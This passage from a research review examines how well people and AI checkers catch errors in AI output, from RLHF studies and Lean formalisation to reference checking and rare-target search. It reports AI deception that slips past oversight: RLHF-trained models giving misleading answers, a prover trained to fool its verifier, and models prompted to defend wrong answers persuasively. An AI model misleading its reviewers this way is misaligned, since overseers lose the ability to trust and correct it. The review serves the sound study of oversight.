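*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison of a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating for satisfaction. In a test about marketplace products, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements. The study did not measure whether people noticed these problems, so it has no detection rate.

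In their version of this test, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to score well with the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct, and then used its solutions to improve the verifier for the next round. People's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. But these judgments came from the same flawed pilot as those on the sneaky solutions, and the comparison was between rounds, not between the model before and after training.

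### People and newer models

Newer experiments have mostly tested whether an explanation makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI model. When the model explained its answer but gave no links to sources, 78.2% of people's own answers were correct if the model was right, and only 17.2% if it was wrong. Compared with an answer alone, an explanation made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

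*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same pattern when people could not verify the answer themselves. Both the model's written reasoning and explanations written after the fact made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw a "dual explanation". In both studies, people became more willing to accept answers in general, which looks more like a lower threshold for acceptance than the loss of ability to judge answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

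The models in these studies wrote their explanations during ordinary tasks. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) instead had a model write explanations designed to make wrong answers persuasive, and showed them to more than 200 people. Participants trusted these answers almost as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations. The effect was strongest on harder tasks and in fact-heavy subjects such as medicine, and weaker in mathematics and law. Fan and colleagues measured how much participants said they trusted an answer, not whether they caught the error.

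A possible reason is that people judge an answer by its appearance when checking it is hard. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, none of which shows that an answer is true. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini to problems about digital circuits. For seven of the problems, no model matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgments called a wrong answer correct. However, the students had to say which model was right, and this may have led them to assume that one was.

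Help from another AI model does not necessarily solve the problem. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. The 416 participants checked an AI's answers for factual mistakes, bias and unsafe actions, some of them with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on which of two assistants people used. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes on their own and only 20.6% with help. These cases were probably difficult, since people caught so few of the mistakes even without an assistant. The assistants' own mistakes were natural and not meant to mislead anyone.

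Nobody appears to have repeated the human tests by Wen and colleagues with corrected training or with a current model. The best recent figures for deliberately misleading answers come from tests with AI checkers. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to very hard science questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku rejected 93.9% of the wrong answers when Sonnet only argued for them, and 90.9% when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. With 198 attempts in each condition, chance could explain the difference.

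These rates are far higher than the human ones in the table above, but Sonnet only had instructions to mislead, while Kirchner and colleagues trained the sneaky prover to do so over many rounds. The test also had no matching set of correct answers defended in the same way, so it is unclear how much of Haiku's success came from recognising errors and how much from being hard to convince.

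## Whether rates for planted errors hold for real ones

Anyone who relies on human review wants to know how many real errors get past it, which is not quite what the experiments measured. Suppose reviewers in an experiment caught 60% of the planted errors. To conclude that reviewers at a company or a journal catch about 60% of the real ones, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.
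2. Reviewers in the experiment read the way they would at work.
3. Errors are about as common in the experiment as they are at work.
4. The people in the experiment are about as able as the people who do the real job.

Each premise fails to some extent in most of the experiments, and the failures don't all bias the rate in the same direction.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The first premise is hard to test because nobody has a full list of the real errors in most documents. OpenAI's comparison of inserted and natural bugs does not settle it, because someone had already caught every natural bug in the set. In mathematics, people can now get closer to a full list by translating published proofs into Lean, a computer language that rejects any step that does not follow, whether or not a reader ever noticed a problem.

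The largest case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, producing about 43 million lines of code in 24 days.

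The translation exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables, and missing conditions in theorems. Axiom counts 34 as noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a false claim. Axiom and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, proved a new theorem to fill the gap. The classification itself turned out to be correct.

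Most of the errors in the proof had no effect on its conclusion, whereas researchers usually plant mistakes that matter, such as a biased trial or a bug that makes a program misbehave. The proof's errors were also much sparser than those in the *BMJ* training experiment, where each trial report had 14 planted errors in a few pages. A missing condition is probably harder to notice than a wrong number, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

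Nobody can calculate a detection rate from Axiom's list, because there is no full count of the errors that readers found and corrected in the decades before it. Specialists do find some errors. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, thank 18 people by name for reporting errors in a later, rewritten version of the proof. The errors that remained in the published articles are largely those that readers missed or never corrected, so they are probably harder to find than a typical real error.

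Some errors that readers overlook ruin the result. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to translate a widely cited 2006 physics paper into Lean and found that its theorem was wrong. The paper stated that a certain condition guarantees a stable solution, but Tooby-Smith found an unstable case that meets the condition. He thinks the mistake is unlikely to affect later papers that cite this one, but suspects that many physics papers contain similar mistakes.

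If real errors are more often omissions and unstated assumptions than planted errors are, experiments will overstate how many real errors people catch. Selecting planted errors for difficulty has the opposite effect, as when OpenAI discarded bugs that its AI critic always caught.

### Disagreement that looks like a false alarm

An experimenter who plants an error also decides what counts as wrong. In ordinary work, competent people disagree about that, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) illustrates. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's automated tests are good enough for real software projects. Four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests.

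The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They knew that some of the patches were human-written but not which ones. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, about 32 of the 47.

If all 47 of those patches were sound, the maintainers had a false alarm rate of 32%. But they could only accept a patch or request changes, and a request for changes can mean that the code works but is clumsy or doesn't follow the project's conventions. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so at least half of the patches they turned down were, in their own view, nearly good enough. Simon Ritter, an executive at the software company Azul, says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion".

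Some of the other rejections may have been justified, because the original reviewers could have missed a real fault. The projects' standards may also have changed since they accepted the patches. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. With only 47 patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

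METR used the 68% to adjust the results for AI patches. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included code that did not fix the reported problem, code that broke something else, and poor quality. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

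This kind of disagreement can also distort experiments in which reviewers only accept or reject work, because reviewers with strict standards raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Asking reviewers to name the error corrects the detection rate, but the false alarm rate stays too high unless everyone agrees on what counts as sound work.

### Invented citations

The second premise is that people in an experiment read the way they would at work. Someone told to find errors will probably check places that a busy reviewer skips, such as references. AI has recently made references much less trustworthy, because language models sometimes cite works that do not exist.

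GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented references, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI research conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by the company's Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 references that staff confirmed as invented in whole or in part. These appeared in 51 papers according to the text and 53 according to the table, or about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

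GPTZero attributes the references to language models that authors used while writing. It infers this from how the references look, though the inference is often safe. One reference lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another lists "John Smith and Jane Doe".

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 references by type. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working link or identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari argues that the references got past reviewers because each combined several plausible features. That may be true of the ones with working links, since a reviewer who clicked would have found a real paper. But it cannot explain "Firstname Lastname", which nobody who read it would have accepted. Most reviewers probably didn't check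 the references at all. Ansari also notes that some papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, had received scores of 8 out of 10 from reviewers despite containing invented references.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such references, but academics without one have found the same problem elsewhere. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

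Nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught before publication, so these counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate. They do show that easily found errors can survive review, since a quick search for the title could have exposed most of these references. People asked to check a reference list in an experiment would probably have a high detection rate, but that rate would be a poor guide to how many invented references get caught when nobody is assigned to check them.

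The gap may be smaller for the parts of a document that reviewers do read, since the *BMJ* reviewers who did not know they were in an experiment did about as well as the others. Some experiments also lower detection rates by limiting people to 45 seconds or 3 minutes, whereas at work they can take their time, look things up and question the author.

### When errors are rare

Errors were far more common in most of the experiments than they are in carefully produced work.

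| Experiment | Share of items with an error |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's planted bugs | All |
| Security flaws in Java code (Braz and colleagues) | All |
| Manuscripts sent to journal reviewers | All |
| School mathematics solutions (Kirchner and colleagues) | Half |
| Answers about long texts, before training (Wen and colleagues) | About half |
| AI-drafted messages to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

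Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for target objects in crowded images, somewhat like the X-rays airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key by habit. After hundreds of images without a target, people press the "absent" key almost automatically and realise a moment later that they had seen one. To test this, they had 20 young adults search for tools, such as hammers and saws, among toys, clothes and other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

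| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rarer. With corrections, misses still rose from 4% to 10%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because with ten people in the group the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real effect.

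The false alarms in the last column also fell as tools became rarer. For the group without corrections, d′, a signal detection measure that combines misses and false alarms, was about 3.7 at all three frequencies. These people could apparently still tell images with a tool from images without one equally well, and only became less ready to report a tool. The calculation is rough because each false alarm rate comes from only four to seven responses, but it agrees with Fleck and Mitroff's view that people had not stopped seeing the targets.

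Later experiments suggest that haste is only part of the explanation. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people searched for two kinds of target at once, one rarer than the other. Haste should make people miss both kinds at the same rate, but they missed the rarer kind more often. Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly, but this didn't reduce misses. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have simply waited before starting to search, so the extra time didn't help.

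Mitroff later found a much larger effect in a game whose players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items appearing more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that the detection rate followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players would also have had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

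Rare targets are even easier to miss when they are vaguely defined. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for some specific objects and also for anything in a broad category. When the two types were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the broad ones. When only a fifth of the targets were broad, they missed 5% and 37.5%. Reviewers looking for "anything wrong" with a document have a very broad target. If most of what they find is typos and awkward wording, they may become worse at noticing the occasional mistake in the reasoning.

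None of this applies directly to documents. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than 3 seconds per image, and a slip of the hand can hardly explain a miss in an hour-long code review. Fleck and Mitroff also point out that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, showed no significant effect of rarity in a large study. To measure the effect of rarity on document review, researchers would have to put the same errors into a batch of mostly flawed documents and a batch of mostly sound ones. Biro and colleagues suspected such an effect in the doctors they studied but tested only one error frequency.

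A change in reviewers' threshold for rejecting documents could still affect how many errors they catch at any reading speed, and they have good reason to raise it when few documents are flawed. The reviewers in the earlier example caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected 30% of sound documents. If only 10 documents in 1,000 were flawed, they would catch 6 and reject 297 sound ones, which few employers would tolerate. If they became more cautious and rejected only 10% of sound documents, with the same d′ of 0.78, they would catch about 31% of the errors. That is half as many as before, even though their ability to tell flawed documents from sound ones would be unchanged.

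A detection rate from an experiment full of errors may therefore be too high for work in which errors are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to the search task to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. An organisation could do something similar by slipping planted errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, much as the SAGE air-defence system did with its radar operators.

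### Experts with time and tools

The fourth premise is probably false when experts do the real review, because they are likely to find more errors than the reviewers in these experiments did. Many of those reviewers were contractors, students or volunteers, who had little to lose if they missed something. A maintainer who will have to fix the code later, or an engineer who has to sign off on a bridge, has more reason to be thorough and usually knows the material much better.

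METR's study includes a little evidence on natural errors in AI-written code. Besides patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, the maintainers reviewed 31 that had failed them, covering 27 reported problems. They approved a failing patch for only one of the 27, which is far better than most of the detection rates in the experiments above. However, they also rejected about a third of the good human patches, so they may have rejected some of the failing patches for reasons unrelated to the fault that the tests exposed. The patches were also short. The human solutions to these problems changed about 17 lines on average.

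Few experiments test experts who have days to spend on a long document. The journal studies come closest, because their reviewers were specialists doing a familiar job, but those in the *BMJ* training experiment spent less than two hours on each paper and found about 30% of the major errors. Whether two working days would have helped them find many more depends on why they missed the rest. If every error was equally easy to notice and they ran out of time, the search model from the section on length predicts that 16 hours would raise detection to about 94%. If they could only ever notice half of the errors, and had a 60% chance of finding each of those in the time they spent, detection would level off at 50%.

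Knowledge and tools could help people find some of those other errors. A statistician can rerun an analysis, and a programmer can write a test for a suspicious case. But many people use AI for work outside their field, where they may be worse at finding errors than the people in the experiments, so the published rates could be too high for them.

Experts with enough at stake may also avoid reading the document at all. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that about two weeks later, five outside physicists said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, and relied on the computer to check the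 individual steps. They had not checked the 1,147-page written proof line by line, and said they did not claim to fully understand it.
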